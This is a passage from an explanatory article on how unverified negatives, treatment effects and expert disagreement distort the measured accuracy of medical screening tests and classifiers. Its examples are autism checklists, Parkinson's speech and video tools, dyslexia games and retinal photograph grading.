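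A Swedish study of autism screening provides data for comparing these designs. *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population* (Lassebro, Morin and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,178 children who had been born very early, very small or seriously ill. When the children were about two, their parents filled in the checklist, known as M-CHAT, which has 23 yes-or-no questions about a toddler's behaviour. The team then searched the national patient register for autism diagnoses up to the end of 2022. They found diagnoses for 83 of the 263 children the checklist had flagged and 50 of the 1,915 it had not. The checklist had therefore flagged 83 of the 133 diagnosed children, a sensitivity of 62.4%.

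Since the register covers both groups, it is possible to work out what the same children would have shown under other designs:

| What happens to children who test negative | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Usual direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register covers all of them (the actual study) | 62.4% | 91.2% | Small if the register is complete |
| Clinicians examine a random tenth, and the analysis leaves out the rest (partial verification) | 94.3% | 50.9% | Sensitivity too high, specificity too low |
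| Nobody examines them, and all count as healthy | 100% | 91.4% | Sensitivity too high, specificity slightly too high |
| They get a weaker check that finds half of the missed cases (differential verification) | 76.9% | 91.3% | Varies with the check; here sensitivity is too high |

In the partial verification row, the examined tenth contains 5 missed cases and about 187 healthy children. The analysis keeps all 180 false alarms but only a tenth of the children the checklist correctly cleared, so specificity drops to about half. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how the tenth was chosen. Differential verification can also lower sensitivity. For example, if the second check were a questionnaire that wrongly labelled many healthy children as autistic, each of them would count as a case the checklist missed.

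Precision is 31.6% in every row because it depends only on the flagged children. A study that examines only positives can therefore report precision safely. *Validation of the modified checklist for Autism in toddlers, revised with follow-up* reported it this way in 2014, in a validation covering 16,071 toddlers. Clinicians evaluated those who still seemed at risk after a second round of questions to their parents, and 47.5% of the children who met the final cut-offs received an autism diagnosis.

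Even measured precision can be too low when children who screen positive are never evaluated. In *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers*, 30 children who had tested positive were never evaluated, mostly because their parents saw no problem, and the analysis counted all 30 as not autistic. If any of them were autistic, their correct positive results were counted as false positives. The study also counted 12 children who had screened negative among its 48 autism cases, which gives a sensitivity of 75%. It found those 12 because their doctors became concerned about a year after the screening. Any other autistic children who had screened negative but whose doctors were not concerned by then would be missing from the count.

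### What longer follow-up found in autism screening

The M-CHAT has the best evidence on what happens when researchers follow up people who tested negative. *Sensitivity and Specificity of the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers* (Wieckowski, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled 50 studies of the original and revised versions and found a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 94%. Accuracy was higher in studies that confirmed cases at the time of screening than in studies that followed children over time.

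In The Transmitter's *Journal Club*, Roald Øien, a professor of special education and developmental psychology, objected that most of the studies behind these figures treated children with a negative screen as not autistic without any follow-up. Kristin Sainani, an epidemiologist, noted that sensitivity fell below 60% in the studies that tracked such children for more than six months. Lassebro and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 57% from the same meta-analysis for primary care when researchers looked for missed cases in registers or medical records.

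Sensitivity was lower still in a hospital network that screened nearly every child. Guthrie, Wallis and colleagues (2019) reported in *Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network* on 25,999 toddlers seen at clinics of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, 91% of whom had taken the M-CHAT. The team followed their health records until the children were between four and eight. The checklist had a sensitivity of 38.8% and a precision of 14.6%. Schenkman (2019) reported in *Standard screen misses majority of toddlers with autism* that 20,375 of the children had usable records and 454 of these had an autism diagnosis by age eight.

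These figures imply that the checklist flagged about 176 of the 454 children with autism and missed about 278. If the hospital had followed up only the flagged children and counted the rest as healthy, it would have recorded 176 cases and a sensitivity of 100%. It would have estimated the autism rate at 0.9%, not the 2.2% found through follow-up.

The 278 missed children are only about 1.4% of the toddlers who tested negative. Earlier, a similar share of wrong healthy labels hardly affected the scores, because those errors were independent of the classifier's. Here every wrong healthy label belongs to a child the checklist missed, so the labels hide exactly the errors that sensitivity is supposed to count. Specificity hardly changes. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) summary of the study gives specificity as 94.9% and the share of negative results that were correct as 98.6%.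 But 97.8% of all the children were not autistic, so a parent who knew only the autism rate could have been almost as confident as one whose child tested negative.

Other cohorts gave similar results. *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway*, a review, cites a study by Carbone and colleagues of 36,233 toddlers in another health system, where sensitivity was 33.1% and precision 17.8%. The M-CHAT's predecessor, the CHAT, looked promising when researchers first tested it on 18-month-olds, but *Autism screening at 18 months of age* notes that it had identified only 38% of the children who had an autism diagnosis six years later.

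Some of the gap between 83% and 39% has other causes. Sainani points out that the meta-analysis includes older toddlers, and autism is harder to recognise at 18 months. In Philadelphia, the checklist did somewhat better among children who took it twice, flagging about half of the later cases. Nearly 60% of the toddlers whose score called for a follow-up interview never got one, which probably lowered precision because the interview is meant to weed out false alarms. Øien raises the more basic difficulty that a diagnosis at age seven shows the checklist did not catch the child, but cannot show what a specialist would have concluded on the day of the screening. Such a child should count as an error for a programme that aims to find every child who will need support, but perhaps not for a developer who wants to know whether the checklist reproduces a specialist's judgement of a two-year-old.

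Follow-up through records also has its own bias, usually in the test's favour. A positive screen prompts an examination, so flagged children are diagnosed sooner. In Sweden the median age at diagnosis was 3.9 years after a positive screen and 5.3 years after a negative one, so a study that stops early misses more diagnoses in the second group. The youngest children in the Swedish cohort were only about three when follow-up ended. Lassebro and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those born by 2017, and the estimates changed little. But follow-up of any length misses autistic people who are never diagnosed, so even the estimates of 62.4% and 38.8% may be too high.

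Researchers can reduce the problem in advance. In *Autism Screening in the First Year and Beyond*, children took several screening tests at several ages, and those who screened positive on any test at any age were invited for an evaluation. Clinicians evaluated over half the sample, including many children who had passed a given test. The team classified the rest as not autistic only if later surveys also raised no concerns. This is much more expensive than examining only the children who screen positive on one test, and it can still go wrong if all the tests miss the same children.

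### Self-declared health in Parkinson's studies

Undiagnosed cases among the controls distort measured accuracy less when the condition is rare. Parkinson's disease causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement, and it often changes the voice. In *Detecting Parkinson Disease Using a Web-Based Speech Task*, Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2021) recorded 726 people reading aloud a sentence that contains every letter of the alphabet. The 262 people with Parkinson's came through clinics and support groups, and the 464 controls came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The controls said they had no diagnosis, and no clinician checked this. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.753.

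Assuming a deliberately generous prevalence of 1%, the paper estimates that at most 4.6 of the controls might have the disease without knowing it. The number is probably lower, because the 1% includes people who already have a diagnosis, and the paper puts the undiagnosed share at about 20% of all patients.

By the AUC formula from the previous section, if 1% of the controls had undiagnosed Parkinson's, the true AUC would be 0.756 instead of the measured 0.753, provided the undiagnosed cases sound like the diagnosed ones. At 5%, which is hard to believe, it would be 0.766. Unverified negatives therefore cannot explain the classifier's modest score. A bigger worry is the difference in recruitment. The controls were on average eight years younger than the patients, and 65% of the controls were women, compared with 39% of the patients. The basis for the positive labels is also unclear, because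 the patients' Parkinson's was self-reported according to the abstract but clinically verified in every case according to the discussion.

Five years later the same research group tested a broader tool. In *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* (Islam, Adnan and colleagues, 2026), people smiled, tapped finger and thumb together, and read the sentence aloud in front of a webcam, and a classifier combined the three recordings. Its accuracy was between 80.2% and 80.6% across three test groups with 320 recording sessions.

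Two doctoral students with experience of Parkinson's videos watched the 38 sessions in which the classifier had flagged someone recorded as not having Parkinson's. They noted signs resembling the disease in 23. Islam and colleagues suggest that some of these people may have had undiagnosed Parkinson's, or that some visitors to the public website may have imitated the symptoms to see what the tool would do.

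If all 23 sessions came from people with undiagnosed Parkinson's, specificity would be 87.7% rather than the measured 73.8%. This is an extreme assumption, since it means that about one in six of the 145 sessions labelled healthy came from someone with the disease. The true number of hidden cases is probably higher than prevalence in the general population suggests, because the studies that supplied the data included carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of Parkinson's. But the students' observations are weak evidence for any particular number. They reviewed only the classifier's errors, so it is unknown how often they would have noticed similar signs in people the classifier had cleared. Video quality was poor in 20 of the 38 false positives, and in 22 the participant had not followed the instructions, so many sessions had more than one possible explanation. Even specialists see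 Parkinson's in videos of people labelled healthy. When three neurologists watched recordings of 30 participants, one had a specificity of 38% and another 63%, although both figures are very uncertain because so few of the participants were healthy.

Islam and colleagues also compared the model's accuracy by label source. It was 77.8% in 63 sessions with self-reported labels and 80.9% in 257 with clinically validated labels. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.57), and they concluded that the model performs comparably in both groups.

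The comparison is evidence against very inaccurate self-reported labels. If a quarter of them were wrong at random, accuracy in that group should have been around 65%. But the comparison cannot show that the two kinds of label are equally good. The smaller group had only 63 sessions, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 14 points worse to 8 points better. If 5% of the self-reported labels were wrong, independently of the classifier's errors, that alone would produce the observed three-point gap. The result is therefore consistent with both perfect self-reports and an error rate high enough to matter.

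The comparison is even less informative about unverified negatives, because "clinically validated" does not mean that a doctor examined the controls. In one of the two external test groups, the controls were caregivers with no diagnosed movement disorder, and in the other they were people who reported having none. The published specificities imply that these two groups contain 79 control sessions. The self-reported category has only 63 sessions in total, so at least 16 of the 79 must be in the clinically validated category. Both categories therefore contain unverified negatives, and the comparison would show no gap if hidden cases lowered measured accuracy equally in both. Testing for the problem would require a neurologist to examine a sample of the controls, including some who had tested negative on the classifier.

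### Leaving out people who suspect they have the condition

Researchers sometimes try to protect their labels by removing the people they are least sure about. *A Universal Screening Tool for Dyslexia by a Web-Game and Machine Learning* describes one such study, of a game called MusVis that uses sounds and shapes instead of words so that children can play it before they learn to read. The team recruited children aged 7 to 12, mainly in Germany and Spain, and most of the controls came from four schools. A parent or teacher answered yes, no or maybe when asked whether each child had a dyslexia diagnosis. The team removed 48 participants who were suspected of having dyslexia but had no diagnosis, and kept 313, of whom 116 had a diagnosis. The best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.74 for German and 0.69 for Spanish.

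The team removed the 48 to have precise data, which was reasonable because putting them all in either group would have added wrong labels. Some of them presumably had dyslexia and others did not. But the remaining children are easier to tell apart, because they either had difficulties clear enough for a diagnosis or had none that any adult had noticed. Stahlmann and colleagues warn of the same effect when a study drops people with in-between results, such as those in the early stages of a disease. The people who are left no longer resemble those who will take the test, so accuracy may look too high.

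In a real screening programme, the children whom MusVis left out are the most important ones. A child with a diagnosis doesn't need screening, and parents are most likely to try an online test when they already suspect something. Suppose a classifier is right about 74% of the clear-cut children and does no better than chance on the doubtful ones. If 48 doubtful children had stayed in a group of 361, accuracy would have fallen only to 71%, but if doubtful children made up half of the test takers, it would fall to 62%.

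Excluding children with suspected dyslexia does not remove the cases nobody suspects. A child with dyslexia whose parents and teachers had noticed no problem would have been marked "no" on the form and would still be in the control group.

Some evidence suggests that people whose disease status is doubtful are not harder to classify. Zawad, Tumpa and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Assessment of Parkinson Disease Using Deep Learning on Structured Mouse-Trace Data*, asked 261 people in Hawaii to trace lines on a screen with a computer mouse. They kept 33 participants who suspected they had Parkinson's, but had no diagnosis, as a separate group. They trained classifiers on people who reported a diagnosis and on controls, then tested them on separating these 33 from other controls. The best model's F1 score was 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the best model in cross-validation without the suspected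 cases.

The pilot study is small, and it counted all 33 people as having Parkinson's, although nobody had examined them. The score therefore measures how well the classifier recognises people who believe they may be ill, some of whom may have another condition or none. If the classifier flagged a healthy person in that group, that counted as a success. If a neurologist had examined the 33, the same recordings could have shown how the classifier performs on the people a screening test is meant for.

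## What happens when therapy, training or medication has changed the symptoms?

A study can misjudge a classifier even when every label is correct. A teenager who was diagnosed with dyslexia at eight and then had years of reading lessons still has dyslexia, but may now play a spelling game much like their classmates.

When a classifier misses someone because therapy has altered their symptoms, the miss is real, and measured recall is the true recall for the people in the study. Wrong labels, by contrast, make the two differ. The mistake comes when somebody applies the measured figure to people who have never had therapy, the main target of screening. Rechecking the diagnoses or examining the controls would not reveal the problem.

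### The 2016 Dytective study

Rello and other colleagues published a smaller study of the Dytective game in 2016, four years before the study with 3,644 participants. It had 243 participants, 95 of them diagnosed with dyslexia. The team tested the classifier on each participant after training it on the other 242 (leave-one-out cross-validation). Accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 60.9% for a rule that labels everyone healthy. It rose to 85.85% after the team selected the most useful inputs, but such a rise can be partly illusory if the selection uses data from the people used for testing.

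The team then tried the classifier on 100 new people, ten of whom had dyslexia, and reported an accuracy of 83%, a recall of 90% and a precision of 36%. Only one set of counts fits these percentages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexia | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No dyslexia | 16 | 74 | 90 |

The recall of 90% is therefore based on ten people, nine of whom the classifier identified. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. A classifier with a true recall of 75% would identify at least nine of ten cases about a quarter of the time.

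In the error analysis, the people with dyslexia whom the classifier missed were mainly teenagers and students who had been diagnosed more than five years earlier and had since received intervention. The classifier missed only one of the ten new cases, so this pattern must come mainly from the original 243 participants.

Therapy is a plausible explanation, but the analysis cannot separate its effect from that of age. Anyone diagnosed more than five years ago is likely to be a teenager or an adult, and an exercise that is hard for an eight-year-old may be easy for a twenty-year-old student, with or without therapy. To isolate the effect of therapy, the team would have needed to compare them with people of the same age with dyslexia who had never had help.

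Practice may also have affected the results. Some of the test exercises came from a game used to train spelling in children with dyslexia. A participant who had played that game had already practiced part of the test, and could do well on it without reading or spelling any better elsewhere.

### One recall figure for two groups

Suppose that a classifier finds 90% of people with dyslexia who have had no training and 60% of those who have. If a share *t* of the cases in a study are trained,

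measured recall = (1 − *t*) × 90% + *t* × 60%.

The next table also gives precision for a group in which 10% have dyslexia, calculated with the 82.2% specificity from the 2016 test on new people.

| Share of cases with training | Measured recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 36.0% |
| 25% | 82.5% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 75% | 31.9% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| 100% | 60% | 27.3% |

A sample split equally between trained and untrained people gives a recall of 75%, which is 15 points too low for the untrained people and 15 points too high for the trained ones. Two research teams could test the same classifier and report recalls of 82.5% and 67.5% only because one recruited through schools and the other through therapy centres.

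The same arithmetic applies to the 80.6% recall in the 2020 study. If a third of its 392 cases had had training, and the forest found 60% of them, it must have found about 91% of the others. The published figure would then be too low for untrained children. But undiagnosed children, some of whom may be among the controls, may have milder difficulties, which would make the figure too high for them. Estimating the recall for undiagnosed, untrained children would require knowing the size of both effects, which might cancel out.

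### How much reading lessons change

The assumed drop from 90% to 60% is large, so it is worth comparing with what teaching achieves. *Uncovering subgroup heterogeneity in dyslexia intervention outcomes using explainable machine learning* (Tan and Ali, 2026) covers 132 students in Singapore with a dyslexia diagnosis who had been taught the links between letters and sounds for an average of 34 months. An algorithm sorted the students into 65 responders and 67 non-responders by their gains in reading and spelling.

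The team retested some of the students years later. In the largest responder subgroup, the 19 retested students had gained about 9 points in word reading and 10 in spelling during the lessons, and they still had those gains more than five years after the lessons ended. These are standard scores, which compare a student with others of the same age and have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In the largest non-responder subgroup, 13 students had dropped by about 8 points in reading and 7 in spelling. A drop in a standard score can mean that a child learned more slowly than other children, without forgetting anything.

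The split into two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clustering method had to produce at least two groups and would also have divided a smooth range of outcomes. There was also no comparison group to show what would have happened without lessons. But the outcomes varied widely, so knowing that someone has had therapy is a poor guide to how they will play the game.

Teaching has a modest average effect. Tan and Ali cite a meta-analysis of 71 reading interventions in which the benefit was 0.37 standard deviations at first and 0.22 about a year later. *Emerging technologies and neuroscience-based approaches in dyslexia* (Niu, Ni and Zhu, 2025) found promising short-term results for newer methods, such as virtual-reality games and brain stimulation, but limited evidence of lasting gains in literacy.

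A rough calculation turns these effects into recall. Assume that the classifier's scores for untrained cases follow a bell curve, that its threshold catches 90% of them, and that training moves the scores as much as it moves reading ability. Then:

| Change after training | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Average benefit at follow-up (0.22 standard deviations) | 86% |
| Average benefit at first (0.37) | 82% |
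| Gain of 9 points, as in the responder subgroup | 75% |
| Drop of 8 points, as in the non-responder subgroup | 97% |

A recall of 60% would require an improvement of a full standard deviation. Ordinary lessons achieve much less than that on average, though practising the test's own exercises might be enough. Some people could even become easier to detect after training, if their classmates improve more over the same period.

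Intensive tutoring can have a stronger effect on the data a classifier uses. In *Cognitive tutoring induces widespread neuroplasticity and remediates brain function in children* (2015), Iuculano, Rosenberg-Lee and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 children aged 7 to 9 while they did sums. Half of the children had a mathematical learning disability. A classifier put 25 of the 30 children (83.3%) in the correct group. After eight weeks of one-to-one tutoring, the team trained and tested a classifier on new scans with the same labels, and it was right about 13 of the 30, which is no better than guessing.

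Both figures are imprecise because they come from 30 children, with intervals of about 65% to 94% before tutoring and 25% to 63% after it. A more recent study, *Integrated number sense tutoring remediates aberrant neural representations in children*, supports the general finding, since tutoring again made the brain activity of children with mathematical disabilities more like that of other children.

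These children had also caught up in arithmetic, so their labels may no longer have been right. The same can happen with dyslexia. The diagnoses in Tan and Ali's study required reading and spelling scores more than one standard deviation below average, and a student whose scores have since risen above that cutoff might not get the diagnosis today. Whether the classifier is wrong to classify such a student as not dyslexic depends on the purpose of the test, as it did for the toddlers whose autism was diagnosed years after a negative screen.

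### Parkinson's disease with and without medication

Medication allows a cleaner comparison than teaching because researchers can record the same person twice within a day or a few weeks. The main drug for Parkinson's disease is levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, the chemical that patients lack. Patients are "on" when the drug is working and "off" when they have not taken it for about 12 hours or more.

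Suppa, Costantini and colleagues (2022), in *Voice in Parkinson's Disease*, recorded 108 healthy people and 115 patients, who held a vowel and read a sentence aloud. Of the patients, 57 were at an early stage and had never taken levodopa, while 58 were at a later stage and took it regularly. The team recorded 31 of the later-stage patients both off and on the drug. These were the accuracies in telling patients from healthy people:

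| Patients | Vowel | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage, never treated | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Later stage, off levodopa | 93.5% | 81.5% |
| Later stage, on levodopa | 82.8% | 96.6% |

Levodopa made patients harder to recognise from the vowel and easier to recognise from the sentence. The team concluded that the drug "improves but does not restore" the voice. That fits the vowel result, but they do not explain why the sentence became easier to classify. The groups were small and differed in size. Because the team trained a new classifier for every comparison, the figures show whether a medicated voice can be told from a healthy one, not how a classifier trained on untreated patients would perform on treated ones.

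Thies, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic speech analysis combined with machine learning reliably predicts the motor state*, partly explain why the speech task matters. They recorded 78 patients before and after a dose of levodopa. After the dose, patients' voices were less hoarse and their pauses shorter, but vowel length and speaking rate did not change. A held vowel depends mostly on voice and breath, so a classifier that uses it should be more sensitive to medication than one that relies on pronunciation. A classifier distinguished recordings made on the drug from those made off it with an AUC of 0.74. They included only people who respond to levodopa and always recorded them off the drug first, so practice may account for some of the change.

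How well movement reveals medication state also depends on the task. In *Can Gait Features Help in Differentiating Parkinson's Disease Medication States*, the best accuracy in distinguishing patients on medication from those off it was 73%, in a test that includes rising from a chair without using the arms. The drug's effect was harder to detect at slower walking speeds.

In *Distinguishing Parkinson's Patients Using Voice-Based Feature Extraction and Classification*, Celik and Akbal (2025) used five algorithms to sort voice recordings of 80 people into three classes: healthy, medicated and unmedicated. In the main comparison, all five did worst on medicated patients, scoring 40.4% to 77.3%, compared with 74.8% to 82.4% for unmedicated patients. Celik and Akbal attribute this to changes that the drugs cause in speech. For screening, though, it matters how many medicated patients were classified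 as healthy, since those mistaken for unmedicated patients would still be referred.

*Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection* (2025) cites earlier work that found medication had limited effects on speech, and most of its 208 patients had taken their medication before the recording. Overall, the evidence supports a moderate effect that depends on the patient, the task and the measurements, so it does not support a fixed correction for medication.

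### When a classifier learns from treated cases

Treated cases affect a classifier's training as well as its testing. A random forest scores a new player largely by how many similar players in the training data had dyslexia. If some treated children with dyslexia play like healthy children, their positive labels raise the score of every healthy child who plays that way. The forest can then detect the treated children only by flagging more healthy ones, which lowers its AUC.

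Treatment may also have effects that the classifier can learn to detect instead of the condition. If only children with dyslexia had used the spelling game that supplied some of the 2016 exercises, unusual skill at those exercises would predict dyslexia in the dataset but would not help find children with dyslexia who had never played the game.

Kurbatskaya, Låder and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Signal*, found signs of such an effect in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They used data on 40 people with Parkinson's, recorded both on and off medication, and 41 people without it. They trained classifiers on one state and tested them on other people in both states:

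| Patients in the training data | Tested on medicated patients | Tested on unmedicated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Medicated | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Unmedicated | 55.3% | 56.2% |

Classifiers trained on the unmedicated recordings did little better than guessing, though these recordings should have been easier to learn from if the drug only hid the disease. Kurbatskaya and colleagues conclude that medication is a hidden influence on what such classifiers learn. The 76.0% result shows that the classifier was not relying only on the drug's immediate effect, but patients who skip their medication overnight may still show the effects of years of treatment. Each test set held only about 24 people, so classifying one person differently changes accuracy by about four points.

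The clearest evidence comes from chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is a lung collapsed by air leaking into the space around it, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that most X-rays labelled as pneumothorax in its data already showed a drain. Classifiers performed far worse on patients without a drain, who were still untreated and so at greater risk, than the overall result suggested.

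Later work suggests that models use the drain itself as a cue. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), models were more confident that a patient had a pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested several large pretrained models on small pneumothoraces. When researchers trained only a simple final layer, most models did well on images with a drain, but all were no better than chance on images without one. The models were also poor at outlining the trapped air, with or without a drain. These results suggest that the models had recognised the drain rather than the collapsed lung.

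Treated cases raise measured recall here, whereas they lowered it in the two-group calculation. Treatment can therefore bias a study in either direction, depending on whether it removes the signs a classifier uses or adds new ones.

### When treatment comes between the test and the diagnosis

In the Dytective studies, the diagnosis came first, followed by the therapy and then the game. A different distortion, called the treatment paradox, arises when people take the screening test first and begin treatment before the reference standard is applied. Treatment can work so well that the reference standard no longer detects the disease, and a correct positive result then counts as a false positive.

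Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have an infection, and that a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 of them, along with 90 healthy people. Doctors treat everyone who tested positive, and apply the reference standard two weeks later. By then the treatment has cured half of the 90 infected people it reached, while the ten missed infections persist. The reference standard finds 55 infections, 45 of which the test had flagged:

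| | At the time of the test | Measured two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 81.8% |
| Specificity | 90% | 85.7% |
| Precision | 50% | 25% |

The more effective the treatment, the less accurate the test appears. Unlike the teenager with an old dyslexia diagnosis, the cured patients have wrong labels, at least for the day of the test. The remedy is to apply the reference standard soon after the test, or to delay treatment when that is safe.

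Long follow-up in autism screening could have a similar effect. If a checklist flags a toddler who then gets early support and no longer meets the criteria at school age, a study that relies on later diagnoses would count the flag as a false positive. Researchers who extend follow-up to find missed cases also give treatment more time to change the outcome.

### Do treated people belong in the test set?

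One reply is that an evaluation should include treated people if the classifier will be used on them. In *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech*, Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) argue against defining early Parkinson's as untreated Parkinson's because many patients start treatment soon after diagnosis, so a sample of untreated patients would be unrepresentative and unusually mild. Their benchmark instead includes people in the first two stages of the disease who were diagnosed no more than five years earlier.

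The argument is sound for a tool that monitors diagnosed patients. It is weaker for screening, because people who do not know they have Parkinson's have not started levodopa, and many probably also have mild symptoms. The untreated patients whom Zhong and colleagues consider atypical may be the closest available match to them.

Removing treated patients also shrinks the supply of data, which is already scarce. Zhong and colleagues found that adding more patients to the training data generally helped, even when the added patients were at a later stage of the disease. A team could reasonably train on both treated and untreated patients and test only on untreated ones. Where treatment is planned, researchers can also record people before it starts. One dataset in the benchmark contains recordings that at most 200 Dutch speakers with Parkinson's made before a trial of speech therapy.

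A school deciding whether to screen for dyslexia needs to know how well the test finds pupils who have not yet been diagnosed. Suppose 100 pupils at a school have dyslexia, and half of them have been diagnosed and trained. With the recalls assumed earlier, the test finds 45 of the 50 untrained pupils and 30 of the 50 trained ones, so its recall across all 100 is 75%. The school already knows about the trained pupils, so the relevant figure for its decision is the 90% recall among the untrained ones.

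However, some pupils have had extra reading lessons without ever being assessed for dyslexia. The lower figure is the relevant one for them, and a study that excluded everyone with dyslexia who had received training would overstate the test's ability to find these pupils. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* recommends defining in advance the population to which the result should apply, and reporting where the people studied differ from it.

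Reporting recall separately for trained and untrained cases would serve both purposes without requiring a huge study. If the 95 people with dyslexia in the 2016 study had split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on a true gap of 30 points would have been about 16 points, small enough to detect the gap. Ten cases, as in the test on new people, are too few to detect it reliably.

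## What happens when experts disagree about who has the condition?

The calculations so far have treated every label as either right or wrong. For dyslexia, autism and many findings on medical images, nobody can observe the true condition directly. The label is an expert's judgement, and another expert may disagree.

Experts disagree mainly because one of them has made a mistake, they use different criteria, or the case is borderline. A second review can correct a mistake. Differing criteria require a decision about what counts as the condition, and a borderline case may have no right answer.

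### Slips, criteria and borderline cases

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports all three causes of disagreement in diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that doctors grade from photographs on a five-step scale. The team compared the majority grade of three ophthalmologists with the grade that three retina specialists agreed on after discussion. The two grades differed on 193 of 1,958 photographs, and a specialist looked for the likely reason for each difference.

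Most of the disagreements came from mistakes: in 36% the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in a vessel, and in 20% the cause was an artefact, such as a speck of dust on the lens. Some specialists also used different criteria. When grading swelling at the centre of the retina, they counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the protocol allowed only one. Other photographs fell between grades, such as those of eyes with many haemorrhages, which the official definitions did not clearly class as moderate or severe.

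Diagnostic mistakes in dyslexia include confusing it with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), as Rello and colleagues describe. Many children have both conditions, so one professional may stop at ADHD because it seems to explain the trouble at school, while another also tests reading and records both.

Experts also use different criteria. The Singapore diagnoses in the previous section required scores more than one standard deviation below average. On a bell curve, about 16% of children score that low on any one test, but only 7% fall below a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations and 2% below a cut-off of two. Counting misread words works fairly well in English. However, many Spanish-speaking children with dyslexia read words slowly but correctly, so a professional who counts errors will pass some children whom a professional who times their reading would diagnose.

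There is no natural gap in reading ability between children with dyslexia and other children. A child may score 84 on Monday and 87 on Thursday, so with a cut-off of 85, the child would be diagnosed on Monday but not on Thursday.

Some cases look borderline only because the expert knows too little. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who were grading an AI's answers to health questions, not diagnosing patients. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas real medical uncertainty had no effect. If the same holds for diagnosis, giving experts fuller files would help, though it might not help much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

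### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two specialists who call nearly every child healthy will agree most of the time even if they are guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose that two specialists assess the same 100 children:

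| | B says dyslexia | B says no dyslexia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says dyslexia | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A says no dyslexia | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Two experts agree on 85 of 100 children. One diagnoses dyslexia in 20% of the children and the other in 25%, so by chance they would both say "dyslexia" for 20% × 25% = 5% of children and both say "no dyslexia" for 80% × 75% = 60%, a total of 65%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

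Kappa also depends on how common the condition is. If the specialists agreed on 5 children with dyslexia and 80 without, and split on the other 15 as before, they would still agree on 85 children, but kappa would be 0.32. Kappas from a clinic and a school are therefore not directly comparable.

Measured agreement between experts is often modest. Krause and colleagues cite kappas of 0.40 to 0.65 for grading retinopathy. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the American psychiatric manual in which the kappa for major depression was 0.28. They also cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' concordance was 75.3% overall but 48% for the borderline category of atypia.

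Even good experts can have a low kappa: two who are each 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and who err independently, reach only 0.39 when 10% of people have the condition. Kappa can also be high because the experts make the same mistakes. If both specialists counted misread words, they would agree about almost every Spanish-speaking child and overlook the same slow, accurate readers.

Graders can have a high kappa and still miss many cases. The retina specialists' individual grades had kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 with the grades they later agreed on, yet each specialist alone had found only 74% to 82% of the eyes with moderate or worse disease. The study used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, so calling a moderate case mild lowers kappa only slightly, even though the patient may not get a referral as a result.

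### Relabelling a national eye-screening programme

*Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures how much expert mistakes had distorted one classifier's scores. It uses 736,083 retinal photographs of 237,824 people from Lifeline Express, a nationwide screening programme in China. Certified graders had labelled each photograph for whether it showed retinopathy serious enough for referral. One grader saw every photograph, a second checked all the positives but only 15% of the negatives, and a more senior grader settled disagreements.

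In earlier validation, the classifier had a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 98.5%. Measured against the programme's labels, these fell to 79.6% and 91.6%. To find out why, the team randomly sampled 880 apparent misses and 2,710 apparent false alarms from the photographs on which the classifier and the label disagreed. Two ophthalmologists graded them again without seeing the label or the classifier's result, and a senior colleague decided the cases where they differed.

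Of the 880 apparent misses, 560 (63.6%) were label errors: the eye did not have referable disease, and the classifier had been right to clear it. Of the 2,710 apparent false alarms, 140 (5.2%) were real cases that the graders had missed. The graders had often mistaken the effects of severe short-sightedness for retinopathy, much as a professional may mistake ADHD for dyslexia, and they had often overlooked the scars of laser treatment. The team applied both error rates to the whole dataset:

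| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 36,401 | 39,391 |
| Cases missed | 9,339 | 3,396 |
| False alarms | 57,886 | 54,896 |
| Correctly cleared | 632,457 | 638,400 |
| Sensitivity | 79.6% | 92.1% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Precision | 38.6% | 41.8% |

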